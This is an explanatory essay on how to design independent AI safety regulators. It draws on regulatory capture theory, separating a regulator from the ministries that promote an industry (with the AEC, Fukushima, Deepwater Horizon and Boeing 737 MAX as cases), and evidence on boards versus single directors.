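# Board composition and independence of national AI safety regulators

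## What an independent regulator is for and what threatens it

An AI safety regulator has the legal power to set rules for companies that build artificial intelligence, check whether they comply, and stop or punish them when they do not. A government that creates one has to decide whether it sits inside a ministry, how many people make its decisions, who can appoint and dismiss those people, and who funds it. These choices affect how well the regulator can resist pressure from the companies it oversees and the politicians who created it. AI regulators are few and new, so most of the evidence comes from banking, energy, telecommunications, nuclear power and other industries that have been regulated for decades.

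### The parts of a regulator

A regulator is a public body, or a private one under public supervision, that sets or enforces binding rules for an industry. *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, draws on a survey of 48 regulators in 26 countries. It associates the word "regulator" with legal powers such as licensing, accrediting, inspection and enforcement. The OECD's *Independent Sector Regulators and their Relationship with Competition Authorities* (2019), by the economist Sean Ennis, separates independent regulators, which make their own decisions subject to appeal in the courts, from ministerial regulators, which work inside a government department, and from self-regulators, through which an industry polices itself.

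In a typical independent regulator, the board holds the legal powers and takes or oversees the decisions. A board whose members run the regulator full-time is usually called a commission. The chair leads the board. Under the board, a full-time chief executive heads the staff of inspectors, engineers and lawyers who do the daily work. Non-executive members sit on the board but manage nobody; their job is to question the chief executive and to vote. In some regulators, one person is both chair and chief executive.

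### Why a legislature gives power away

Legislatures delegate to regulators partly because a specialised staff can read test results for every drug, reactor or AI model, which legislators cannot do. But a department under a minister could employ the same staff, so the need for expertise does not explain why anyone would want a regulator to be independent of the minister.

Governments keep regulators at a distance to make their own commitments credible. A government that promises strict rules today will often have good reasons to relax them later, and companies know it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best policy when the time comes to carry it out.

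Suppose a minister announces that no company may release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, until it has passed a strict safety test. To use invented figures, a developer could do safety work during training, costing $0.5 billion, that would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. This would save the public $4 billion in expected harm, so the minister's promise is sensible.

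The developer skips the work, and its model fails the test when it is ready for release. Repairs would take nine months. The minister's economists estimate that the delay would cost $5 billion in lost output and lost ground to foreign rivals, while the repairs would still prevent only $4 billion in expected harm. Even a minister who cares only about the public good will therefore waive the test. The developer skipped the work because it expected this. Although nobody made a mistake, the country ends up with $4 billion of avoidable risk because a company saved $0.5 billion.

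Elections make it worse, because the jobs and headlines arrive before the vote and an accident, if there is one, probably comes after it. A minister worried about the next election might waive the test even if the delay cost only $1 billion.

Handing the decision to an independent board can break this chain, because its members do not stand for election and, as the OECD notes, their mandate can run past the electoral cycle. But insulation from elections is not enough by itself. A board told to weigh safety against economic growth would compare the same $5 billion and $4 billion and reach the same answer. Either the legislature must also limit the board to deciding whether the model passed, or the board must care more about its reputation with the next ten developers than about the case in front of it. In both cases, the board will sometimes hold back a model that the public would have been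 better off having. A later majority can also rewrite the statute, so delegation makes breaking the promise slower and more embarrassing, but not impossible.

Independence also improves the evidence that companies produce. A company will give a minister who already wants to say yes just enough evidence to defend the decision publicly, but it has to produce better evidence to persuade a body that is harder to please. This is one argument for leaving drug approvals to an agency even if legislators had the time and skill to review the trials themselves.

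### How capture works

All of this assumes that the board shares the legislature's aims. Capture occurs when a regulator's decisions are steered away from the public interest and towards the interests of the industry it regulates. People suspected that this happened before there was any theory of it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly see things as the railroads did as it got older, until it became "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people".

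The political scientist Marver Bernstein turned this kind of prediction into a life cycle in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). Public anger creates an agency, which starts out zealous. Then the public and the legislature lose interest, the agency is left alone with the firms it regulates, and in old age it mostly protects them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think scholars have built too much on Olney's letter, because it proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected the commission to side with the industry eventually.

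The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually wants regulation from the start and obtains it by supporting political parties. The state can offer the industry cash, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products and enforced prices. Parties need votes and resources, so the industry supplies votes, campaign money and jobs for party workers in return. Voters rarely block the exchange because each of them loses too little to make finding out about it worthwhile, while the firms stand to gain a lot.

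Stigler's evidence is weaker than his fame suggests. His best result is that American states in the early 1930s set looser weight limits for trucks where more farmers owned trucks, where railroads ran longer hauls and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. These three variables account for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. When he tried to explain, for each occupation, why some states had licensed it earlier than others, over half of his coefficients were not significant, and he conceded that the results were not robust. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

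Stigler thought it useless to preach to commissioners. Reformers who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". Rules on board members' pay and later jobs are an attempt to do the second.

In the 1990s the theory's focus shifted from votes to information. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models three parties: a legislature, an agency and a firm. The firm knows its costs but the legislature does not, so the legislature allows the firm more money than it needs. The surplus is the firm's rent. Sometimes the agency discovers the firm's costs. Reporting them would reduce the rent, but if the agency keeps quiet, the firm keeps the rent and can share it with the agency.

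In simplified form, let *R* be the rent and *k* the fraction of each dollar's value that the regulator still receives after the firm disguises it as a favour or a future job. The firm can offer the regulator up to *kR* for its silence, so the legislature can count on an honest report only if the regulator gains at least *kR* from making one. The legislature can raise the reward for reporting, make favours harder to deliver (a lower *k*), or change the rules so that the firm's secrets are worth less (a lower *R*). The industry's power therefore depends on how much more it knows than the legislature does. In the model, the regulator can help the firm by withholding information, without lying.

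James Kwak, a law professor, thinks self-interest does not fully explain why regulators side with industry. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) describes regulators who sincerely come to share the industry's view because they trust people they see as members of their own group, defer to those with higher status, and listen to those in their social circle. He recounts a visit by staff of the new US consumer finance agency to a large bank in 2010. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, but the person, who worked for the bank's main regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

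The psychology behind this has decent experimental support. In one experiment that Kwak cites, people offered more money to strangers whom the organisers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. It is much harder to establish whether the same effect influences bank supervisors. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) "completely" concedes that every regulatory decision has too many possible causes and that nobody collects data on whose children go to school together.

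Carpenter and Moss want a higher standard of proof for every version of capture theory. They argue that an accusation of capture should state what the public interest was, specifically enough that someone could show the claim to be wrong. It should also show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately acted to bring about this shift and plausibly caused a good part of it. An industry's profit from a rule does not prove capture, because good rules also benefit some parties.

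Kwak's own opening case shows how hard capture is to prove. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, that left Citibank bound only by the law of South Dakota, where it had put its card business because the rules there suited it. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. This looks like capture, but one can argue in good faith that a single set of rules makes credit cheaper for everyone, and the regulator may simply have read the statute that way. Kwak does not decide between these explanations. By Stigler's count, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss call it the closest American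 case, but even there they find proof of the airlines' own role elusive.

Its authors accept that a test this strict will miss some real capture, because they think false alarms are more common and people who allege capture tend to go on to demand abolition. They consider most capture weak, meaning that industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. They also describe corrosive capture, in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced instead of using them to keep rivals out. This is probably the greater concern for an AI safety regulator, because a safety test that nobody enforces puts no burden on the developer but still reassures the public.

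### Capture and political interference

Political interference occurs when ministers, presidents or parties steer a regulator's decisions outside the powers the law gives them. For example, a minister may issue general guidance under the statute, but telephoning the chair about one company's licence is interference. The pressure can be for leniency towards a national champion or for harshness towards a company whose owner funds the opposition.

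Industry pressure and political pressure often occur together. Companies that fail to influence a regulator directly can lobby ministers and members of parliament instead, and the OECD considers this indirect pressure more problematic than open lobbying. In Stigler's theory, companies obtain favourable regulation entirely through their dealings with political parties. Separating the regulator from politicians prevents companies from influencing it this way.

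Independence can also make a regulator more vulnerable to industry influence. Carpenter and Moss observe that the loosening of regulation from inside an agency often results from its increased independence from the legislature, because voters never approved the change and no elected body is watching closely enough to reverse it. Funding is the clearest example. If a regulator depends on an annual vote of public funds, the government can discipline it by cutting its budget. Industry fees remove that threat but may give the firms similar power over the regulator. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the US Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised savings banks and was funded by their fees, seems to have courted banks by promising light supervision. Kwak calls it perhaps the worst offender of the period. Returning such a body to public funding would end its dependence on fees but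 allow the government to threaten its budget again.

So a legislature that wants a more independent regulator has to specify whom it should be independent from. If the legislature fears influence from both ministers and companies, it has to check each safeguard against both.

### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is the protection from outside control that is written in law, such as fixed terms or a ban on ministerial instructions. De facto independence is the freedom from outside control that a regulator has in practice. Researchers have built indices of both, and the two can differ. For example, a chair who hopes for reappointment may still try to guess what the minister would like, even if a statute forbids the minister to give orders.

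OECD officials Faisal Naru and William Below argue in *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence*, published in The Regulatory Review, that a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent than one in a separate body. They attribute the difference to a culture of independence, which the agency has to maintain through elections, price shocks and changes of leadership. This is plausible, though "culture" is vague enough to cover anything the statute doesn't explain. It also gives legislators little to work with, because they can't write a culture into law as they can a rule on dismissal.

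### Why frontier AI is a hard case

A licensing body for frontier AI would decide whether a developer may train, release or use a model. It would have to set a standard, examine the model or the developer's own tests of it, attach conditions to any approval, monitor the model after release and withdraw approval if things go wrong. In an auditing system, outside examiners check whether a developer's claims about its models and safety procedures are true, and an overseer accredits, assigns or disciplines the examiners. A country can have either arrangement or both. Either way, someone outside the company must judge a complicated product on which the company has spent a great deal of money.

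Three features of the industry make that person's position unusually exposed. The first is that there are very few firms. Stigler conjectured that the more concentrated an industry is, the more it can spend on getting the laws it wants. ProMarket (2021) traces this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a compact group can organise more easily than a scattered public. Stigler also expected every politically strong industry to seek barriers to new competitors, and a licence is such a barrier. Some large developers would gain from a costly licence that others could not afford, but as Carpenter and Moss argue, firms unite more easily behind lighter rules, which benefit all of them, than behind barriers that help some and hurt others. Because there are few firms, the regulator's staff will also meet the same few dozen people year after year, and Kwak's social routes work best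 under those conditions.

The knowledge is also concentrated inside those firms. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the information a developer might hide is a bad test result rather than its costs, and *R* is what it earns by releasing the model months earlier than it would if the result came out. For a leading model, that could be a very large sum. An electricity regulator can compare one company's costs with another's and with decades of records, but an AI regulator may have to ask the developer what to test for. The natural solution is to hire people who already know, but most of them will have worked for the developers.

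Finally, regulatory staff can earn far more at the companies than on a public salary scale. Regulators in other industries face the same pay gap, and the OECD reports that a professional culture and "soft" incentives have somewhat made up for it. Nobody knows how far they would do so in AI. Companies can also use the prospect of a job to influence officials without bribing them. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) uses a formal model to show why a firm may prefer to offer a lucrative job later. Unlike a bribe, which has to stay hidden, a hire is public and shows every official still in post that the firm rewards leniency.

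## Separating the regulator from the ministry that promotes the industry

Governments want things from the industries they regulate, such as electricity, oil revenue or a technological lead over a rival country. If one minister is responsible for both an industry's growth and its safety, that minister can settle conflicts between the two in private. The obvious remedy is to put the regulator outside that minister's department. Britain and the United States have instead put their AI testing institutes in ministries that also promote AI.

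### Three legal forms

A regulator can be a unit inside a ministry, an agency with its own staff under a minister, or a statutory body with its own legal powers.

| Legal form | Who can give orders | Who signs decisions | Who controls staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a ministry | The minister and the senior officials in between | An official using the minister's powers | The ministry |
| Agency under a minister | The minister, often through written directions or yearly targets | The agency's head, in the minister's name or under the head's own powers | The agency's head, within limits that the ministry sets |
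| Statutory body | Nobody in individual cases, unless the statute allows it | The board | The board or its chief executive |

The American offshore drilling regulator is part of a ministry, the Interior Department. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum created it in its present form in July 2026 by signing an order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*. Its director works under an assistant secretary and uses authority that the secretary delegates. The order took effect immediately, a later secretary can replace it, and nobody outside the government can enforce it in court.

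Britain's medicines regulator is an agency under the health minister. It has its own chief executive and inspectors, but in law it licenses drugs on the minister's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is also part of a ministry, the Department of Transportation, but Congress gave many of its powers directly to its administrator. Agencies within ministries therefore differ a good deal in how much a minister can interfere.

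The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a statutory body whose five commissioners vote on its decisions. No energy minister can order them to license a reactor. But this legal form only protects the regulator from ministers' orders. The regulator still has a conflict of interest if the legislature also tells it to promote the industry, as happened with the NRC's predecessor.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

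Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and required the AEC, which was already making weapons, to both encourage the new industry and protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that a single agency could not reconcile these jobs. They were staff historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had an interest in that conclusion, but their main example is hard to dismiss.

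In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The design was much more complex than those in earlier applications. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

That June, a congressman accused the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, of letting private industry move too slowly. Strauss replied that the utilities would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend the ceremony, although the AEC was still deciding whether to give them a permit. The AEC then refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. On 2 August the commissioners approved a "conditional" permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily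 approve a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the finished reactor's coolant and some of its fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

Walker and Wellock don't think the AEC was indifferent to safety. They argue that officials could see progress when a reactor was being built, but had to judge whether it was safe. Officials found it easier to assume that someone would eventually solve the safety problems than to assume that companies would build reactors. The AEC's oversight committee in Congress also pressed for faster development and threatened to make the AEC build plants itself.

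The same committee was furious about the permit and asked its staff whether to split the agency. The staff advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress settled for more openness. It wrote the expert panel into law, made its reports on licensing cases public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC put its regulatory staff under a separate director in 1961 and moved them to a different site in 1963.

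These changes did not remove the conflict. In the late 1960s critics wanted the AEC to limit the hot water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers and lakes. The AEC replied that it had legal authority only over radiation, and the courts agreed. But when members of Congress proposed to give it authority over hot water too, the AEC opposed the proposals unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same conditions, because it worried that nuclear power would become less competitive. That may have been a fair concern for energy policy, but it is an odd reason for a safety regulator to turn down authority.

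By the early 1970s, critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. President Nixon wanted a new agency because, after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, he hoped it would license plants faster. Separation thus won support from people who expected opposite results from it. President Ford signed it into law on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that the NRC and a separate energy research agency opened on 19 January 1975.

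Four years later, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated, known as the Kemeny Commission, looked at whether the split had worked. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found evidence that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. It also reported that one of the NRC's own commissioners thought the agency was still geared to nurturing a growing industry.

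The Kemeny Commission also described how this could affect a licence. When a safety problem applied to several plants, the NRC labelled it "generic" and could then finish licensing an individual plant without solving it. Other faults had little to do with promotion. NRC staff had studied warnings that operators might respond wrongly to a small leak, but the lessons never reached the operators. The control room had hundreds of alarms, and more than 100 went off in the first few minutes of the accident.

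The old outlook probably survived because the NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work and much of its staff. Even so, as Walker and Wellock argue, the split made development goals less likely to override the commissioners' safety judgements. In 1956 the AEC commissioners who weighed the experts' doubts about the reactor were also running a programme that needed it, whereas the NRC's commissioners had no such programme after 1975.

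### Japan before and after Fukushima

In 2001 Japan put its new Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. NISA and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, each investigated the accident. The government's Investigation Committee therefore stressed that its inquiry was separate from the existing nuclear administration.

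Parliament set up another inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), the first independent commission it had chartered. Its ten members, who included a seismologist, two lawyers and a local resident, held 900 hours of hearings. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, they found that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture. Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) reported that they called the disaster "clearly 'man-made'" and said those responsible had betrayed the nation's right to be safe from nuclear accidents.

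The inquiry partly blamed NISA's location in a ministry committed to nuclear power, where officials were reluctant to write rules implying that the plants were unsafe. But it gave at least as much weight to the officials' lack of expertise, which moving them to a different ministry would not have fixed. They could not argue with TEPCO's engineers on technical questions, so the industry could drag out negotiations over new requirements, and NISA often left operators to adopt safety measures voluntarily.

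Japanese ministries rotate their officials between posts every few years, which linked the two faults. A safety official who expected to return to the part of the economy ministry that promoted the industry had little time to learn reactor safety and little reason to make enemies there.

The government had proposed an agency under the environment ministry, but the opposition parties wanted a commission with powers of its own and largely got it. Parliament passed the law in June 2012, about two weeks before the inquiry reported, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA that September. The authority has a chair and four other members. It belongs administratively to the environment ministry, but the minister cannot direct its safety decisions.

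The law also has a "no-return rule", which bars the authority's staff from transferring to the parts of government that promote nuclear power. For the first five years it allowed exceptions where a transfer was unavoidable. Officials who cannot go back have less to gain from pleasing the economy ministry. The rule does not stop transfers into the authority, which drew most of its first staff from NISA.

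### Offshore drilling and the Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the Interior Department created in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. The presidential commission on the disaster found that the MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. More drilling brought in more revenue, and stricter inspections could slow drilling down.

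The MMS also lacked resources, technical expertise and adequate rules. Its funding stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to the commission's findings as reported by ARCUS, a consortium for Arctic research. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chair, said that regulators lacked "the capacity and will" to demand high safety standards, according to the University of Alaska Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (2011). Separating the regulator from the ministry might strengthen its will, but an underfunded regulator still can't afford petroleum engineers.

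In 2010 and 2011, the Interior Department split the Minerals Management Service (MMS) into a revenue office, a leasing bureau and a safety bureau, all still within the department. In July 2026, an order by Interior Secretary Burgum recombined the leasing and safety bureaus, leaving only the revenue office separate. Democrats and environmentalists object that this reverses key reforms made after the Deepwater Horizon disaster (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

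The Interior Department argues that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed companies' operational failures, not the way the MMS was organised. It adds that the safety reforms made since then are in regulations that remain in force, and that two bureaus with a common mission were paying for duplicate managers and computer systems.

The department is right that company mistakes were the immediate causes. The presidential commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, according to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*. But the commission also called for fundamental reform of the regulator's structure, to secure its political autonomy and technical expertise. A regulator can share the blame for an accident caused by a company's mistake if a better regulator would have prevented it.

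The argument about regulations is stronger, since the drilling rules bind companies whichever bureau enforces them. But officials still have to decide how strictly to enforce those rules, and their director now also runs leasing. The department says the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. It is too early to know how the merger will affect safety, because the new director has nine months just to settle the structure. But a secretary's order separated the two functions, and fifteen years later another order was enough to reunite them. If a statute had separated them, Burgum would at least have had to ask Congress to allow the merger.

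### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Unlike the AEC and NISA, the FAA did not have the job of building up the industry it regulated, because Congress had amended its statute in 1996 to put safety ahead of the promotion of aviation.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, followed an 18-month investigation. It blamed the aircraft's two crashes on faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. This was one party's report, but Boeing and the FAA both suggested in their defence that the certification had complied with FAA rules.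 That did little to help the regulator, since it would mean that its rules had allowed the aircraft to be approved.

Much of the criticism concerned delegation. Under a programme that Congress required, the FAA delegates some certification work to manufacturers, as Good Morning America explained. Boeing employees check parts of Boeing's aircraft on the government's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. Fortune (2020) listed this conflict of interest among the five main causes of the crashes that the committee identified, alongside Boeing's influence over senior FAA managers.

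The FAA had its own experts, but its managers overruled them "at the behest of Boeing", according to a finding reported in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Better staffing would therefore not have been enough unless the managers listened to the staff. Moving the FAA out of the Department of Transportation would not have changed who paid the people doing the checks, either. An AI regulator that relied on developers to test their own models would have the same weakness, even if it were separate from the ministry.

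### The separation rule in nuclear law

Nuclear law required this separation well before Fukushima. Article 8(2) of the *Convention on nuclear safety*, a 1994 treaty, requires each member country to ensure "an effective separation" between the functions of the nuclear regulator and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Article 8(1) requires countries to give the regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. The convention thus makes separation and capacity two distinct requirements, which fits what the later inquiries found.

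Article 8(2) of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* separates the functions of regulating and promoting nuclear energy, but does not require them to be in different ministries. The convention defines a regulator as "any body or bodies" with legal authority to grant licences and regulate nuclear plants, so a unit inside a ministry can qualify. Japan joined the convention in the 1990s and still put its nuclear regulator, NISA, in the economy ministry. It could argue that a different branch of the ministry handled promotion.

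Under the safety requirements of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear cooperation, governments must make the regulator effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from bodies whose interests could unduly influence it. Each government can still choose the regulator's legal form. A country writing a similar rule for AI could make it more specific by naming the officials who may not give the regulator orders.

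The accident record does not show how strict such a rule should be, because inquiries follow accidents and so do not cover regulators that sat inside a ministry and had none. The case for separation rests more on mechanisms that the inquiries documented, such as the vote in 1956, than on a comparison of accident rates.

### What a separate regulator may lose

Critics of separation argue that a regulator outside the ministry loses a minister who can defend it and colleagues who know what the industry is doing. The history of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission supports their point about political backing. Wellock and Boyle recount how it survived attempts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces the pressure on it through a "near-death experience" in the 1990s to President Trump's executive order on nuclear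 regulation. Trump also dismissed one of its commissioners in 2025.

But a seat in the cabinet offers less protection than the argument assumes. The Department of Energy had a cabinet secretary in the early 1980s and faced attempts to dismantle it at the same time as the NRC. The MMS answered to the interior secretary during the two decades when its budget stayed flat, and a minister who wants more drilling has little reason to push for more inspectors.

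The argument about information also looks weaker in practice. In 1956 the promoters and the safety experts worked for the same agency, and the commissioners had the experts' report when they voted. Sharing an agency made it easier to keep the report from outsiders. At the FAA, too, people inside the agency already had the relevant knowledge when managers overruled them.

A separate regulator needs its own access to technical information. When Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, it gave the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission a research office and told other federal agencies to cooperate with it. The equivalent for an AI regulator would be a legal right to developers' test results and to government AI laboratories' findings on the same models.

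Recruitment is the harder problem. The congressional staff who advised against splitting the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1950s worried that good engineers would not want to spend their careers only checking other people's reactors. AI researchers may well feel the same about checking other people's models. A government that cannot yet staff a separate body could start as Congress did in 1957, with a statutory expert panel that must publish its advice. This leaves the minister in charge but makes it harder to overrule the experts in private.

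## One head or a board, and how the seats are divided

The legislature can give the powers of a regulator outside the ministry to a single director, a full-time commission or a board with a non-executive majority. *Comparing regulatory agencies* (Hanretty and Koop, 2009) surveyed regulators in 88 countries. Of the 171 that reported their leadership structure, 134 had a board and 37 had a single executive. But most of them regulated competition, finance, energy or telecommunications, and only 27 of the survey's 175 regulators dealt with medicines, food or the environment.

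### Comparing the three forms

The table shows what one would expect from each form before looking at any evidence.

| | Single director | Full-time commission | Board with a non-executive majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can decide the same day | Has to gather enough members and settle disagreements | Slow if the board hears cases itself, faster if it leaves them to the chief executive |
| Consistency | Policy can change with each director | Policy changes gradually if members leave in different years | Similar, but part-time members rely on staff to remember past cases |
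| Resistance to pressure | An outsider has to win over one person | An outsider needs a majority | An outsider needs a majority, or a chief executive whom the members trust too much |
| Clear responsibility | One person answers for everything | Members can blame each other, though recorded votes help | The board and the chief executive can blame each other |

Americans have argued about these trade-offs for decades in the case of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The Regulatory Review's *Independent Regulation of Consumer Product Safety* (2026) traces the agency to a temporary commission, which reported in 1970 that consumer products killed 30,000 Americans a year and permanently disabled 110,000. That commission wanted an independent agency, and Congress created one with five commissioners.

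In 1987 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), suggested replacing the members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission with a single administrator. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1987) found that long terms had not produced stable leadership and that independence had not insulated the agency from economic or political pressure. GAO listed stability and independence among the usual reasons for creating a commission. *Administrative Structure of the Consumer Product Safety Commission* adds that the commissioners' votes had not differed much in five years and that most other health and safety regulators had single heads. But GAO acknowledged that it had found no objective way to compare the structures, and it did not show that a single administrator would have stayed longer or faced less pressure.

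The Cato Institute's *Too Many Commissioners* also favours a single administrator, mainly because of delay and partisanship on commissions. It describes how the CPSC put off controversial issues until one party regained its majority. Rules that cap each party's share of the seats can make such deadlocks more likely when a seat is empty. Pittle (2025), a former commissioner, testified that a bipartisan group is "far superior" to one administrator for an agency covering some 15,000 product categories. That breadth is a weaker argument for a board in frontier AI, where the regulator would deal with a few companies and a few dozen models.

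The same argument arose after the Three Mile Island accident. The Kemeny Commission thought that the NRC lacked the management ability to pursue safety effectively, and it recommended a single administrator within the executive branch. An analysis by the NRC warned that the industry might find one administrator easier to deal with, although rules against private contact with the parties to a case could keep the administrator and the industry apart. The NRC kept its five commissioners. More recently, an opinion piece in City Journal proposed an administrator who would report to the energy secretary, to speed up approvals. This proposal combines two separate changes, since a single head can act quickly without reporting to a minister who promotes the industry.

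Whether a single head or a board works better may depend on how much the regulated firms disagree. *Collegiality and efficiency in bureaucracy* argues that firms with opposing interests give the regulator plenty of information, so it needs to investigate less and can benefit from a board's range of views. When the firms' interests align, their information is slanted the same way, which strengthens the case for an assertive single decision-maker. AI developers compete for customers but may share an interest in easy safety tests. A board for AI would therefore need staff who run their own tests, because it could not count on one developer to expose another's weak evidence.

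A single head can also be easier to remove. In 2020, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the US Supreme Court denied the consumer finance agency's sole director the protection from dismissal that the Court accepted at the time for multi-member agencies.

### Experiments on group decisions

The CPSC dispute leaves open whether a group decides better than one person. Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, suspected from his time there that committees were slow. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, Blinder and Morgan (2000) tested this in two experiments, each with 20 groups of five students.

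In the first, a computer simulated an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70 per cent of one colour, and players had to guess which. They earned 60 points for a correct guess and lost one point for each draw between the change and the guess. The students played some rounds alone and others as a group around one screen. Groups averaged 86.8 points and individuals 83.7, a difference of 3.7 per cent. Groups guessed the right colour 89.3 per cent of the time and individuals 84.3 per cent.

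In the second experiment, the students set interest rates in a simulated economy and tried to keep unemployment near 5 per cent and inflation near 2 per cent. Groups scored 3.5 per cent better than individuals. Their first rate change was in the wrong direction in 9.5 per cent of games, compared with 15.7 per cent for individuals.

In Blinder and Morgan's experiment, groups of students needed no more data than individuals before they acted, which surprised the two researchers. They did not time the decisions, but they were "quite certain" that groups took longer. The extra time would matter to a regulator that had to withdraw a dangerous model within hours. A board can deal with this by letting its chief executive order a temporary halt, which lapses unless the members confirm it within a few days.

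Groups that needed a majority scored about the same as groups that needed unanimity, because once three or four students agreed, the others usually agreed immediately. This weakens GAO's argument that the commissioners' similar votes were a reason to doubt the value of having several, since the students also ended up agreeing and still did better than they had alone.

Later experiments also found that groups make better decisions than individuals. Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, had economics students play a similar game and found that committees of five did better than individuals. Part of the gain came from cancelling out bad play, and they attributed the rest to members learning from each other. Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the interest-rate game with 252 students at Berkeley. Groups scored 86.6 and individuals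 81.1. After adjusting for the players' ability, groups of eight scored only 1.3 points more than groups of four, and groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one.

The students all wanted the same high score, and nobody with a stake in the answer was lobbying them. The experiments are decent evidence that groups make fewer mistakes on well-defined problems, but they don't test whether a board resists pressure better than a single director.

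### When five votes are better than one

A calculation that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785 shows how a group can outperform its own members. Suppose that five board members vote on whether a model is safe. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if at least three members are right:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
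- exactly four: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three members are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are. The total is 0.837, so the board is right about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a single director with the same ability as each member. A board of seven would be right 87 per cent of the time, and a board of eleven 92 per cent.

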